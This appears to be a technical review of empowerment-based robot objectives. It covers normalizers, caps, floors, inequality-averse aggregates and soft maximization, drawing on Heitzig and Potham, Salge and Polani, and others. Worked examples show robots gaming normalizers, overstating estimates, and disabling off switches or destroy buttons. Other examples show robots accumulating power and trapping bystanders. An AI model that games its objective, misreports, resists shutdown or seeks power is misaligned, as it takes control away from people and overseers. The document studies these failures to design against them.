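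A designer could recalculate the normalizers continuously as the robot's empowerment grows, but the robot could then improve its score by changing the divisor. Suppose the human term is the person's current empowerment divided by the highest value that the robot could still provide. If the person has 8 of 10 possible bits, the score is 0.8. If the robot then destroys some of the equipment that the person uses or could use, leaving 6 of 6 possible bits, the score rises to 1 even though the person has lost two bits. Setting w to zero doesn't help, because the fault is in the human term.

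Running averages can also hide how much empowerment a person has lost. If human empowerment falls steadily, the running mean follows it down and the running standard deviation grows with the speed of the fall. With β = 0.01 and no other variation, the normalized human term settles at about −1, whether the person loses 0.01 bits per step or 0.1. When the decline stops, the term returns toward its usual value, even if the person has hardly any control left.

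The robot could also exploit the standard deviations that divide the two terms. It could make a person's empowerment fluctuate more, which increases the human standard deviation and makes each bit of human empowerment count for less, or keep its own empowerment steady so that its standard deviation shrinks and each bit of robot empowerment counts for more.

False reports are another problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post on joint research with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, notes that no normalization of the kind it considers is immune to lying unless one party dictates the result. For example, if a robot supplies the estimate of K_H, overstating it makes a loss of human control count for less in the sum.

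The robot has a reason to change a normalizer only if it counts the change when comparing plans. A designer can remove that reason by scoring every plan with the normalizers' current values. The robot then won't reduce what is possible for the person in order to improve the ratio. Its other actions may still change the normalizers as a side effect, and the next decision will use the new values.

A safer choice is to freeze the normalizers at a baseline, such as their values before the robot starts work. In the example, six bits divided by the original ten gives 0.6, so the robot's score falls when the person loses control. The fixed probabilities that MacAskill and his co-authors use serve a similar purpose. Frozen normalizers become outdated, but if the robot's term is clipped, growth in the robot's empowerment can't weaken the cap.

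### Fifty robots with small weights

A cap on each robot does not limit the combined effect of many. Suppose that 50 robots jointly maximize one sum, in which each robot's normalized term has a weight of 0.02. The weights add up to 1, and the proof now gives

human loss ≤ K_H × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₀) = K_H

The robots could therefore take all of the human's empowerment. With a human normalizer of 10 bits, each robot accounts for a loss of at most 0.2 bits, or about 13 percent of the human's options. Fifty such losses in succession would leave about one option in a thousand.

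The solution is to give all robot terms one shared weight budget. If the 50 weights must add up to 0.02, each robot gets 0.0004 and the total loss is at most 0.2 bits. The budget has to cover the whole group, since otherwise a software agent could raise its total weight by copying itself. Separate companies would also need to agree on how to divide it.

As its final step, the method of Liu and colleagues rescales the sum of the normalized rewards so that its size does not grow with the number of rewards. This shrinks the human term along with the robot terms, so unlike under a shared budget, the human's share of the total still falls with each robot the designer adds.

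If each robot maximizes its own sum, even a shared budget may fail to protect the person's empowerment. Suppose a person can use a door only when two locks are open, each robot controls one lock, and each gains slightly by closing its own. Once one lock is closed, closing the other takes no more options away from the person, so both robots may keep their locks closed at any positive weight. Maximizing a joint objective avoids this because opening both locks together is then one of the options compared.

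### What strong optimization does to control outside the human term

Clipped terms, frozen normalizers and a shared budget protect only what the human term measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to everything else. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so lowering any attribute makes it possible to raise another.

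They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final. With further assumptions, they show that people's overall utility can fall below any level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In their example, a recommendation system optimizes two of four things that matter to its designers, such as advertising revenue and the quality of users' engagement. Total utility rises and then falls, whichever two the designers choose.

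For empowerment, an omitted attribute might be a person's ability to inspect the robot's records, if the model of the human's sensors leaves them out. The cap could limit the person's measured loss to 0.2 bits while the robot removes all access to the records. The theorem describes a worst case, because not every omitted form of control competes with the measured ones. It also requires an objective that keeps rising with each attribute it includes. A clipped robot term stops rising at 1, so beyond that point it gives the robot no reason to sacrifice anything else, but the human term can still give it a reason.

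Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite this problem as a reason not to maximize fully. Their robot chooses better-scoring actions more often but not always, because even a careful measure of human power will probably miss something important. This makes the robot less likely to sacrifice what the measure leaves out, but it also means the robot sometimes chooses actions that are worse for people.

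Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. The robot could keep all omitted attributes at their current values, though they acknowledge this is hard when those attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, people could regularly update the objective to include the attributes that matter most to them at the time. They prove that such updates can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene.

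Regular reviews would also let people recalculate outdated normalizers themselves. But the robot must not interfere with the reviews, and it has an incentive to interfere if a new normalizer would lower its score. The human term would therefore have to include people's ability to change the objective, or that ability would be one of the omitted attributes.

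## Limiting how much robot empowerment can ever count

A normalizer caps the robot's term only while the robot's empowerment stays below the normalizer. A designer can instead use a bounded transform, a function that approaches a limit however large its input grows. Heitzig and Potham build their 2026 objective on such a function. They apply it to people, not to the robot, to stop gains for powerful people from outweighing losses for people with little power. Applying it to the robot can stop a powerful robot's gains from outweighing a person's losses, but it also makes a disabled robot's first few bits of empowerment very valuable.

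### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham do not use empowerment. They measure how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals, where a goal is any set of states of the world that the person might want. For each goal g, the robot predicts how the person would act if they had that goal. It then calculates C_g, the probability that the person attains the goal, with a small deduction for each step of delay. Individual power, in bits, is

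I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so a goal that is certain to be achieved counts for more than two goals that each have a 50% chance. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. With that value, full control over a single choice among k outcomes gives log₂ k bits, and leaving everything to chance gives −log₂ k bits.

A person with a perfectly reliable light switch can attain two goals for sure, lamp on and lamp off, and so has one bit of individual power. If the switch works nine times out of ten, individual power is 0.70 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. Empowerment is larger than individual power for someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss, when each coin has its own two outcomes. The outcome always reveals which coin the person chose, so empowerment is one bit. But the person can attain each of the four outcomes only half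 the time, so individual power is log₂(4 × 0.5²), or zero.

A person's mistakes also lower individual power, because C_g depends on what the person would probably do. Empowerment, by contrast, assumes that the person uses the channel optimally. Without noise, mistakes or delay, both measures equal the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can choose.

### From axioms to an aggregate

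To combine the power of many people into one number P, Heitzig and Potham start from axioms, most of them familiar from welfare economics, and prove which formula satisfies them all. The argument has five steps:

1. P depends only on people's individual powers, treats everyone alike and rises when anyone's power rises. People whose power is the same in two situations do not affect which of the two ranks higher. P must then be an increasing function of a sum, in which each person contributes f(I) for some increasing function f.
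2. Under the axiom of disempowerment focus, adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. So f(I) must approach zero as I grows.
3. If every goal takes longer to attain, everyone loses the same number of bits, and this must not change which situation ranks higher. Only three shapes of f pass this test: a rising exponential, a straight line, and −2^(−ξI) with ξ (xi) above zero.
4. Inequality aversion requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. Limited trade-off requires that some losses for one person cannot be made up by any gain for another who started with equal power. Either axiom leaves only −2^(−ξI).
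5. When there is only one person, the values of P for two unrelated situations must add up, which makes the outer function a logarithm.

The result is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h), summed over all people h

The straight line in the third step is the plain sum of bits. It fails inequality aversion because moving a bit from one person to another doesn't change the sum, and it fails limited trade-off because a large enough gain can offset any loss. Disempowerment focus already rules it out, since a straight line has no upper limit.

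With ξ = 1, P is 4 when two people have 5 bits each. If one has 9 bits and the other has 1, the total is the same but P drops to 0.99, and it stays below 1 however much the more powerful person gains. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) uses the same family of formulas, known as Kolm social welfare, to cover the range from utilitarian to egalitarian views. When ξ is close to zero, P ranks outcomes almost as the plain sum does, and when ξ is very large, P depends almost entirely on the least powerful person.

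### How much one person can lose for the sake of others

Heitzig and Potham derive a guarantee for a person's last bit, which they call Corollary 4.1. Suppose that one person and k others all have one bit each. If

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

then no gain for the k others can make up for the one person's fall from one bit to zero.

The proof compares the sums inside the logarithm, where a larger sum means a lower P. Before the change, the k + 1 people contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 under the condition on k. Afterwards, the person with zero bits contributes exactly 1, and the others still contribute more than zero, however powerful they have become, so the sum rises and P falls.

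At ξ = 1, the guarantee holds only against a gain by one other person. If two others each rise from one bit to more than two, P increases even though someone has lost their last choice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, uses ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last binary choice against any one other person's gain. The 2026 paper leaves ξ open.

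In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) study the same function with income in place of power. They ask how much one person may lose so that another, who starts with the same income, can become infinitely rich. For this function the answer is a constant, 1/ξ bits in the notation used here, or log₂(k + 1)/ξ bits if there are k gainers.

| ξ | Number of others whose unlimited gains can't offset a last bit | Largest loss for one equal's unlimited gain (bits) | Options kept |
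|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 79% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1 | 93% |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 0.03 | 98% |

The largest loss is the same at every starting level, so a person's tenth bit is as well protected against gains to others with ten bits as a person's last bit is against gains to others with one. Relative to what they have, people with very little get the weakest guarantee. At ξ = 1, someone who starts with half a bit could lose all of it so that one other person who also has half a bit can gain. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this a serious disadvantage of the function.

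### Adding a robot term

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate covers humans only, so the robot's own power has no place in it. As a worked extension, suppose that a designer treats the robot as one more member of the group, with a small weight. With ξ = 1 and empowerment in place of individual power, the robot maximizes

−2^(−E_H) − w 2^(−E_R)

Both terms are negative and approach zero as empowerment grows. If the robot starts at a bits, even unlimited growth adds only w × 2^(−a) to the sum. A human who starts at H bits can then lose at most

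log₂(1 + w × 2^(H − a)) bits

Fleurbaey and Zambrano give the unweighted version of this formula for people who start with unequal incomes. The table applies it at w = 0.01.

| Robot's empowerment at the start (bits) | Largest loss for a human with 10 bits | Largest loss for a human with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.49 | 13.36 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 8.36 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

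A robot's growth from 5 bits to a million can thus offset a human's loss of at most 0.4 of their 10 bits, which is about a quarter of their options. In a sum of raw bits at the same weight, a robot's gain of just 1,000 bits would offset the human's loss of all 10.

Raising a disabled robot's empowerment from zero, however, can justify a human loss of 3.5 bits, which would leave the human with about 91 of 1,024 options. Most of that value comes from the robot's first bit. Restoring a single yes-or-no choice to the robot justifies a human loss of 2.6 bits, compared with 0.01 bits in the raw sum.

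The reason is that the exchange rate is no longer constant. For small changes it is

w × 2^(E_H − E_R)

so it doubles with every bit by which the human is ahead. When both have 10 bits, the rate is 0.01. When the human has 10 and the robot none, it is about 10, so the robot would give up ten human bits for one of its own if both changes were very small. The inequality aversion that protects a weak person from strong ones also favors a weak robot over a strong person. A higher ξ makes this worse. If both exponents use ξ = 2, the largest losses for a human with 10 bits rise from 0.40 to 1.75 for a robot that starts at 5 bits, and from 3.49 to 6.68 for one that starts at zero.

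The off switch is the most important case, since shutdown takes a robot's empowerment to zero. Suppose the human has 10 bits of empowerment, one of which comes from the off switch, and is certain to turn the robot off. Disabling the switch lowers the human's term by 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, and raises the robot's term by almost the full weight of 0.01. The robot therefore disables the switch, as it would at any weight above about 0.001. If the human had 20 bits, the weight would have to be below one in a million to prevent this. The transform removes the effect of the robot's size but makes the safe weight depend steeply on how much power the human has.

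If the human might not use the switch, the result depends on whether the designer averages over outcomes before or after applying the transform. Suppose the robot with 1,000 switches is shut down with probability q, so its average empowerment is 1,000(1 − q) bits. If the designer transforms this average, the robot is almost indifferent to shutdown unless q is above 99.7 percent, because even a few dozen bits are close to the limit. If the designer transforms the value of each possible outcome and then averages, the robot disables the switch whenever q is above about 10 percent. Heitzig and Potham average transformed values under uncertainty because they want the robot to avoid even a small risk of disempowering people. In the extension, the same caution would apply to the robot's own shutdown.

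A designer who has only one person to protect can avoid most of this by leaving the human term in bits and transforming only the robot's:

E_H − w 2^(−E_R)

The robot's term still cannot rise by more than w, but w is now measured in bits of human empowerment. At w = 0.01, no recovery or growth of the robot can outweigh a loss of more than a hundredth of a bit for the human. With several people, however, simply adding up their bits would no longer protect those with the least power.

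### Caps and floors

A hard cap is simpler than a transform. The robot maximizes

E_H + w × (the smaller of E_R and B)

where B is the cap in bits, much as in clipping a normalized term. The human's loss is then at most wB, which is half a bit for a cap of 50 bits and w = 0.01. Staying switched on is worth no more than that to the robot, so it would leave alone an off switch that gives the human one bit.

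A floor, like the threshold for counting robot empowerment, sets a minimum for the human, such as 9.5 bits, but it forbids every policy that leaves the human below that minimum. The next table compares the largest losses for a human who could have had 10 bits, with w = 0.01 for each method that uses a weight.

| Design | Robot grows without limit from 5 bits | Robot grows without limit from 0 bits |
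|---|---|---|
| Raw bits | 10 | 10 |
| Both terms transformed | 0.40 | 3.49 |
| Only the robot's term transformed | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Robot's term capped at 50 bits | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Floor of 9.5 bits for the human | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cap and the floor allow the same loss here, but enforcing the cap requires measuring the robot's empowerment correctly, while the floor requires only a correct measurement of the human's. With several robots, the losses allowed by separate caps add up, as they do with small weights, but a floor that every robot respects still limits the total loss to half a bit.

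A floor does not protect human empowerment above it. A robot that otherwise maximizes raw bits may reduce the human's empowerment to the 9.5-bit floor if it gains enough by doing so. A floor on average empowerment is weaker because it also allows gambles. A 5 percent chance of losing everything and a 95 percent chance of keeping 10 bits average 9.5 bits.

Heitzig and Potham consider using their measure of long-term human power as a constraint, for example by requiring that it never fall below its initial value. They warn that such a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If a flood destroys the only bridge out of a town and every available policy leaves a resident with 9 bits or fewer, no policy satisfies a floor of 9.5. The designer then needs a second rule, such as choosing the policy that comes closest to the floor. A cap avoids this problem because it limits the loss relative to the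 best policy still available.

One of their suggestions compares an action with the present and not with a fixed level. The robot first adds up the transformed power over future steps:

L = −log₂ E[ Σ γ^t 2^(−ηP_t) ]

Here E[…] is the average over possible futures, P_t is the aggregate after t steps, γ is a discount factor below 1, and η (eta) sets how strongly the robot avoids periods of low power. This is the simplest version of the formula, without extra aversion to uncertainty. An action is permissible only if the average sum it leads to is no larger than the sum if P stayed at its current level forever. Within that limit, the robot could assist whoever it works for.

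The rule allows temporary losses. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, keeping P at 5 bits gives a sum of 100/32, or 3.13. If P instead drops to zero for one step and then stays at 6 bits, the sum falls to 1 + 99/64, or 2.55, so the action is permissible. A strict floor of 5 bits would forbid the action, even if the temporary loss came from closing a road to build a better one.

A higher floor also rules out more policies that would help people in other ways. *How to Take Rights Seriously*, a paper on how to evaluate paths of economic development, treats floors and ceilings as minimal rights that every generation should have. It sets their levels by considering how much each right would reduce welfare, rather than fixing them in advance. A designer could choose a floor for human empowerment in the same way, although the robot should not estimate the welfare loss itself.

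### Soft maximization

The transforms, caps and floors change what the robot values. Soft maximization, Heitzig and Potham's rule of favoring better actions without always taking the best one, limits how strictly it pursues that value. The robot picks each action a with probability

π(a) ∝ 2^(β Q(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after the action. If one action is a bit better than another, the robot chooses it 2^β times as often. At β = 0 the robot acts at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes the action with the highest score. A delay that lowers every Q by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the robot is no more careless about disempowerment in the distant future than about disempowerment soon.

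The parameter β does not change the trade-off rate between bits of human and robot empowerment. The same action is most likely at every β above zero, so a robot whose objective favors disabling the off switch will still tend to disable it. A finite β protects only against errors in the robot's model or in the measure of power.

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested a robot with β = 5 in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a person from part of the floor. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Its preference for better actions was strong enough for this task, where it had few actions to choose from.

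A large action set makes β much harder to choose. Suppose one action is best and 1,000 others are each one bit worse. At β = 5 the robot is 32 times as likely to take the best action as any single alternative, but with so many alternatives it takes the best action only about 3 percent of the time. At β = 20 it does so 99.9 percent of the time. If the robot that can set 1,000 switches at once had one best combination and every other were one bit worse, it would need a β above 1,000 to choose the best one reliably. At that value it would maximize almost perfectly whenever it had only a few options, and β would no longer protect against errors in the measure.

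### Is this much inequality aversion extreme?

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially the inequality aversion behind Corollary 4.1. They reply that it can be justified by the idea of minimal individual rights, which holds that every person is entitled to some control over their own life and that benefits to others cannot justify taking it away. They cite Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), who propose a framework in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* for judging social arrangements by how people decide as well as by what results. In this framework, rights are game forms, or rules about what each person may do and what follows from each combination of actions. This suits a measure of power, since both concern people's options and not just their outcomes.

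The reply works best for a person's last bit, but under the formula the largest loss is the same at every level. At ξ = 1, therefore, no gain for an equally powerful person can make up for cutting someone from 101 bits to 100. It is hard to see how that cut threatens a minimal right. The formula also favors drastic redistribution. Raising one person from two options to four would justify cutting another from 1,024 options to just over four.

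For trades between two equals, though, the aversion is not unusual. Measured in options rather than bits, ξ = 1 corresponds to a coefficient of inequality aversion of 2. At that value, no gain to one of them, however large, can justify the other losing more than half of their options. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite income surveys that found average coefficients of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample of people in Ontario. They also expect people to favor even higher values when asked how much one person may lose for another's gain. Attitudes to income may not carry over to options, but these surveys give no reason to think that ξ = 1 is too high.

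The difficulty is greater in large groups, where the guarantee can be both too weak and too strong. A right to a last choice would normally hold however many people stood to gain from taking it away, but at ξ = 1 modest gains for two others are enough to override it. To protect the last bit against the gains of 1,023 others, ξ has to be 10. At that value, no benefit to one equally powerful person could justify a loss of more than a tenth of a bit, or about 7 percent of someone's options. A floor would protect the last bit in a group of any size without making the robot so averse to small losses above it, as long as some available policy can meet the floor.

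## Leaving out the robot term and letting human empowerment set the rate

A cap or a floor limits how much empowerment people can lose for the sake of the robot's own, but the designer still has to choose a number. Salge and Polani suggest a way to avoid that choice. If people build robots to extend their own control, the human term already includes the value of a working robot, as long as it covers a long enough time horizon. The designer could then drop the robot term, and the exchange rate would depend on the situation.

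### From strict priority to a longer horizon

The suggestion grew out of an attempt to replace Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect people from harm first, then obey them, then protect itself. Salge and Polani replace the first law with human empowerment, the second with human-to-robot transfer empowerment and the third with robot empowerment.

Copying the order of the laws would give human empowerment strict priority, so a robot would let all other robots be destroyed rather than scratch one person. Salge and Polani reject such a priority. They think accepting a minor injury to a person can even be in that person's interest, as when the game companion saves itself first and then rescues the player.

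Salge and Polani look for a trade-off that isn't arbitrary by asking why losing all the robots would be so bad. People would have no robots to carry out their commands and fewer to prevent later injuries, and rebuilding them would take up productive work. All of these reduce human empowerment, but later than the scratch does. Salge and Polani therefore conjecture that a robot maximizing only human empowerment would keep itself in working order and respond reliably to people, given a long enough horizon and a good enough model of the future. The other two terms would be short-term substitutes for this calculation. They don't test the conjecture in simulation.

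A more general argument supports part of the conjecture. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals tend to share certain sub-goals. One is to avoid destruction or shutdown, since being disabled would stop a system's progress toward almost any objective. But because the argument applies to nearly every objective, a robot's self-protection doesn't show that it values itself by the right amount. The thesis also predicts that the robot will acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, which Salge and Polani do not discuss.

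### A rate that depends on the situation

Suppose that a person has 10 bits of empowerment in each period without a robot and 14 with one. The robot can scratch the person now, which costs 0.01 bits for one period. If it doesn't, the person loses the robot from the next period on, and rebuilding it takes 50 periods. Adding up the person's empowerment over time gives

loss from the scratch = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

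loss from having no robot = 4 × 50 = 200

The robot therefore scratches the person, although its objective has no term for itself and no weight. It would scratch the person even to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of its own destruction, because the expected loss would still be 0.02 bits.

Dividing the human's loss by the robot's gives an exchange rate to compare with w. In the next table, the robot always has 1,000 bits of its own.

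| Situation | Human loss if the robot is gone (bits, all periods) | Human bits lost per robot bit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot adds 4 bits, rebuilding takes 50 periods | 200 | 0.004 |
| Robot adds 4 bits, a spare arrives after one period | 4 | 0.004 |
| Robot adds 0.01 bits, rebuilding takes 50 periods | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Robot adds nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Robot gets in the way and costs the human 1 bit for 50 periods | −50 | −0.001 |

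At w = 0.01, a weighted sum would credit the robot with 10 bits per period in every row, whether or not its capacity benefited anyone. Leaving out the robot term removes the scale mismatch, and capacity that doesn't help the human then counts for nothing. A megabyte of storage that no person uses doesn't affect the robot's choices, and neither does a longer horizon for the robot's own empowerment.

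But the human horizon then matters more. Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of the computation, and in this example it determines how much the robot may take from the person now to save itself.

| Periods the robot counts, including the present one | Human loss without the robot (bits) | Loss the robot would impose now to save itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 4 | Just under 4 bits for one period |
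| 5 | 16 | All 14 bits for one period |
| 51 | 200 | All 14 bits for 14 periods |

The scratch is harmless, but the same reasoning would also permit the robot to leave the person with no control for 14 periods. The person would lose 196 bits, slightly less than the 200 that the robot contributes later. Salge and Polani compare long-term planning of this kind to environmental laws, which restrict people now to prevent greater damage later. In a democracy, though, people can vote on such laws, whereas a robot with this objective would decide on the restriction itself.

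A designer can reduce this effect by making the robot averse to periods of low human power, as Heitzig and Potham do in their aggregate. With one person and the relevant parameters set to 1, each period at E bits contributes −2^(−E) to the score. Saving the robot would then justify a loss of at most 9.5 of the person's 14 bits in a single period, leaving about 22 options. In choosing those parameters, the designer again sets a trade-off, but between a person's present and future control.

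The result also depends on how the designer measures empowerment over time. If the human term uses only a final sensor reading taken after the 50 periods, the person may have 14 bits whether or not the robot survived. The robot would then have no reason to prevent the loss, unless 50 periods without help had lasting effects on what the person could do.

### Predicting the distant future

The calculation requires the robot to know what its help will be worth many periods from now. Salge and Polani acknowledge that their approach is best suited to short-term interactions. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit. It would need a much longer horizon to recognize that something unwelcome now will help the person later. It would also need to know which actions the person can take and what the person can perceive.

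Computation is one obstacle, because the game companion's six actions can form about 8 × 10³⁸ sequences of 50 actions. Salge and Polani describe several shortcuts, such as extending only the most meaningful sequences or calculating empowerment from a random sample. They note that sampling works well only if the environment has discrete states, contains no randomness and doesn't branch too widely.

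Errors in the model are another. Researchers often train a world model, a program that predicts how an environment responds to actions, but accuracy over one step doesn't guarantee accuracy over many. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compares four such models on simple physical tasks. One, MoSim, had relatively low short-term error, but its error grew exponentially as it predicted further ahead. The error of the other three grew less, perhaps because they gradually lost information about the particular situation and relied on the general dynamics instead.

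*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a related problem in a navigation task. It compares three versions of one world model, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner for distant goals. The more accurate versions tended to overshoot the target. A designer who checks a robot's model only over short periods could likewise choose one that plans poorly over longer periods.

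In the example above, suppose the robot's estimate of its contribution is off by 0.05 bits at first, and the error grows by 10 percent per period. After 46 periods, the error is as large as the contribution of 4 bits.

A robot that is overconfident about the distant future is more dangerous than one that is unsure about it. Salge and Polani point out that uncertainty lowers calculated empowerment in the same way whether the world is random or the robot's model is poor. A very unsure robot will therefore calculate low human empowerment in the distant future for every plan, and the plans will differ little. It will behave much like a robot with a short horizon and may refuse the scratch. An overconfident robot could take away all of a person's control for 14 periods because it predicts that it will add 4 bits, when in fact it adds none.

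### A pause button and a destroy button

In the off-switch example, the robot disabled the switch to protect its own empowerment. Without the robot term, it no longer has that motive, but it may still resist shutdown for the human's sake. Heitzig and Potham analyze this case in their Proposition 10, using their own measure of human power.

The model has one person and one robot. The person can attain y goals with the robot's help and only x without it. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. If both buttons are enabled, the person presses pause with probability p and destroy with probability q at each step. The robot maximizes long-term human power, and its objective has no term for its own power.

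Each button has a cost and a benefit for human power. An enabled button gives the person something more to choose, and the calculation counts this as one additional goal. But when the person uses the button, the robot's help disappears, temporarily after a pause and permanently after destruction. For large x and y, and a robot that discounts the future only slightly, enabling the pause button is better than disabling both if

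p × (y − x) < 1

The left side is roughly the average number of goals the person loses because the robot is sometimes paused, and the right side is the one goal the button adds.

Heitzig and Potham find that the robot disables the destroy button in most cases and leaves the pause button enabled unless p, q or the value of its help is too large. In a numerical example where the person can attain 100 goals with the robot and 90 without it, the robot enables only the pause button as long as p is below about 1/11 and q is not negligible.

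The robot leaves the destroy button enabled only under much more favorable conditions. Heitzig and Potham (2025) again assume that the person can attain 100 goals with the robot and that the discount factor is 0.99. If the person has a 1 percent chance per step of pausing the robot and a 1 percent chance of destroying it, the robot never leaves the destroy button enabled. If the chance of destruction is only 0.1 percent, the robot leaves the button enabled when the person could still attain at least about 92 goals without the robot.

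The robot in these examples is barely useful, since the difference between 90 and 100 goals is only 0.15 bits. A more helpful robot is less willing to accept a pause. The next table applies the paper's formula to more helpful robots, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the two inequality parameters, ξ and η, set to 1. The last column assumes instead that the person can combine the choice to pause with any other goal, so the button doubles the number of goals and adds one bit.

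| Goals without and with the robot | Robot's help (bits) | Pause button stays enabled if p is below (button adds one goal) | Same, if the button adds one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 100 | 0.15 | 1 in 11 | Always enabled |
| 100 and 200 | 1 | about 1 in 200 | Always enabled |
| 1,024 and 16,384 | 4 | about 1 in 240,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The last row describes the robot from the scratch example. Whether it accepts a pause button depends almost entirely on how the designer counts the button. Counting it as doubling the number of goals is more natural if the person can pursue the same goals whether or not the robot is paused, and it makes the robot much more willing to accept a pause. Even then, the robot disables the button if the person is likely enough to use it, as in the off-switch example.

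The proposition also shows a problem with dependence. If the robot expects to remain active, its score hardly depends on what the person could do without the robot, so it has little reason to preserve the person's own skills and tools. As these decline, the robot's help becomes more valuable and it has more reason to disable the buttons.

For example, a robot might choose between two ways of running a household. The first gives the person 14 bits of empowerment with the robot and 10 without it, and the second gives 14.5 with it and 2 without it. A robot that maximizes average human empowerment and expects never to fail chooses the second. If it expects to be out of service more than about 6 percent of the time, it chooses the first.

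Heitzig and Potham suggest building in such an expectation by making the robot assume that it may stop working at any step, with a probability greater than one minus its discount factor (1 percent per step in the examples above). They also propose making the robot assume a small chance of becoming corrupt and working to minimize human power from then on. This assumption should make a destroy button more valuable, because the person could use it to stop a corrupt robot. But the designer would also have to choose both probabilities.

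### Power that the robot gains along the way

A robot whose objective has no term for its own power can still become very powerful. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power seeking and give the example of a robot that does research and shares its findings with people. If only the robot can understand some of the findings, its power may grow faster than theirs.

Their 2025 paper describes a simple version of the problem. A robot opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control separate parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot hands over the switches people can read at once, because this increases human power. It keeps the others, because handing over switches that people can't use would only delay the next box.

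Suppose each box contains ten switches, four of them readable. After 50 boxes, the person has gained 200 bits and the robot 300. The robot has no reason to stop, since every box gives the person four more bits. In this version it leaves its own switches alone. But if it had to flip the switches it kept from each box to get the next one, it would flip them all.

In another version, some switches would destroy the world. Under soft maximization, the robot has a small chance of flipping one. If these switches become more common from box to box, the expected harm of opening another box eventually outweighs the benefit to people. The more random the robot's choices are, the earlier it reaches this point, but the more likely it is to open another box by mistake.

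Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether power seeking is a problem if human power rises with it. As long as the robot's objective and model are correct, the person in the example is better off with every box. The 300 bits become dangerous if the measure of human power leaves out something important, or if someone else takes control of the robot.

A designer could discourage the robot from accumulating power by giving its empowerment a negative weight. If each opened box adds four bits for the person and six for the robot, the robot would stop opening boxes only if the weight were below −0.67. The designer would still have to set an exchange rate, and the same problems of scale would apply to a negative weight.

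### People left out of the human term

Salge and Polani's argument works because robots are tools. Little is lost by ignoring a robot's abilities if they are of no use to anyone, but leaving a person's empowerment out of the objective is a significant loss.

The bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* was in this position and lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. In an office, a scheduling assistant could similarly disempower a team by repeatedly reserving scarce meeting rooms for the manager, making it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

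In the experiments, the user and the bystander move around a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. Each follows a planned path to a goal, and a new goal appears elsewhere once they reach it. The assistant trains in 50-step episodes and receives a reward at every step for the user's empowerment or, under the alternative objective, for helping the user reach the goal it infers. The researchers measure the bystander's empowerment only afterward, so it doesn't affect training.

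They also examined the layouts with the largest losses and found a different cause for each type of assistant:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.
- One that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow passage and stayed in it until the user came that way.
- One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.
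- One that could also freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

The two objectives led to significantly different rates of harm only for the two most capable assistants. The largest difference was in freezing. To estimate the user's empowerment, the assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and has less reason to stop them. This protection comes from a modeling assumption, and the objective still places no value on the bystander's control.

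The random assistant used for comparison may free a trapped bystander by accident, so some of the losses counted in the percentages may reflect missed chances to help, as in the third case, rather than active interference. The user and bystander also follow fixed rules, whereas real people might learn to work around the assistant.

The study measures empowerment over only three steps, so it doesn't test whether a longer horizon would help. A longer horizon might protect some bystanders. If the user is a manager who depends on the team's work, a scheduling assistant that looks months ahead could find that taking all the meeting rooms eventually reduces the manager's own empowerment. But this would protect people only as far as they are useful to the user, so it wouldn't protect a stranger in the same building.

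The human term therefore has to include everyone the robot affects. Dropping the robot term removes the exchange rate between people and the robot, but the designer still has to set one between people when combining their empowerment. When the researchers gave the user and bystander equal weight, the bystander reached more goals and the user fewer. They leave open whether this makes the assistant better or worse aligned with society as a whole. They also note that the method may require unrealistic knowledge of what each bystander can do, which becomes harder to obtain with more bystanders.

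## Whether the protected bits are useful control

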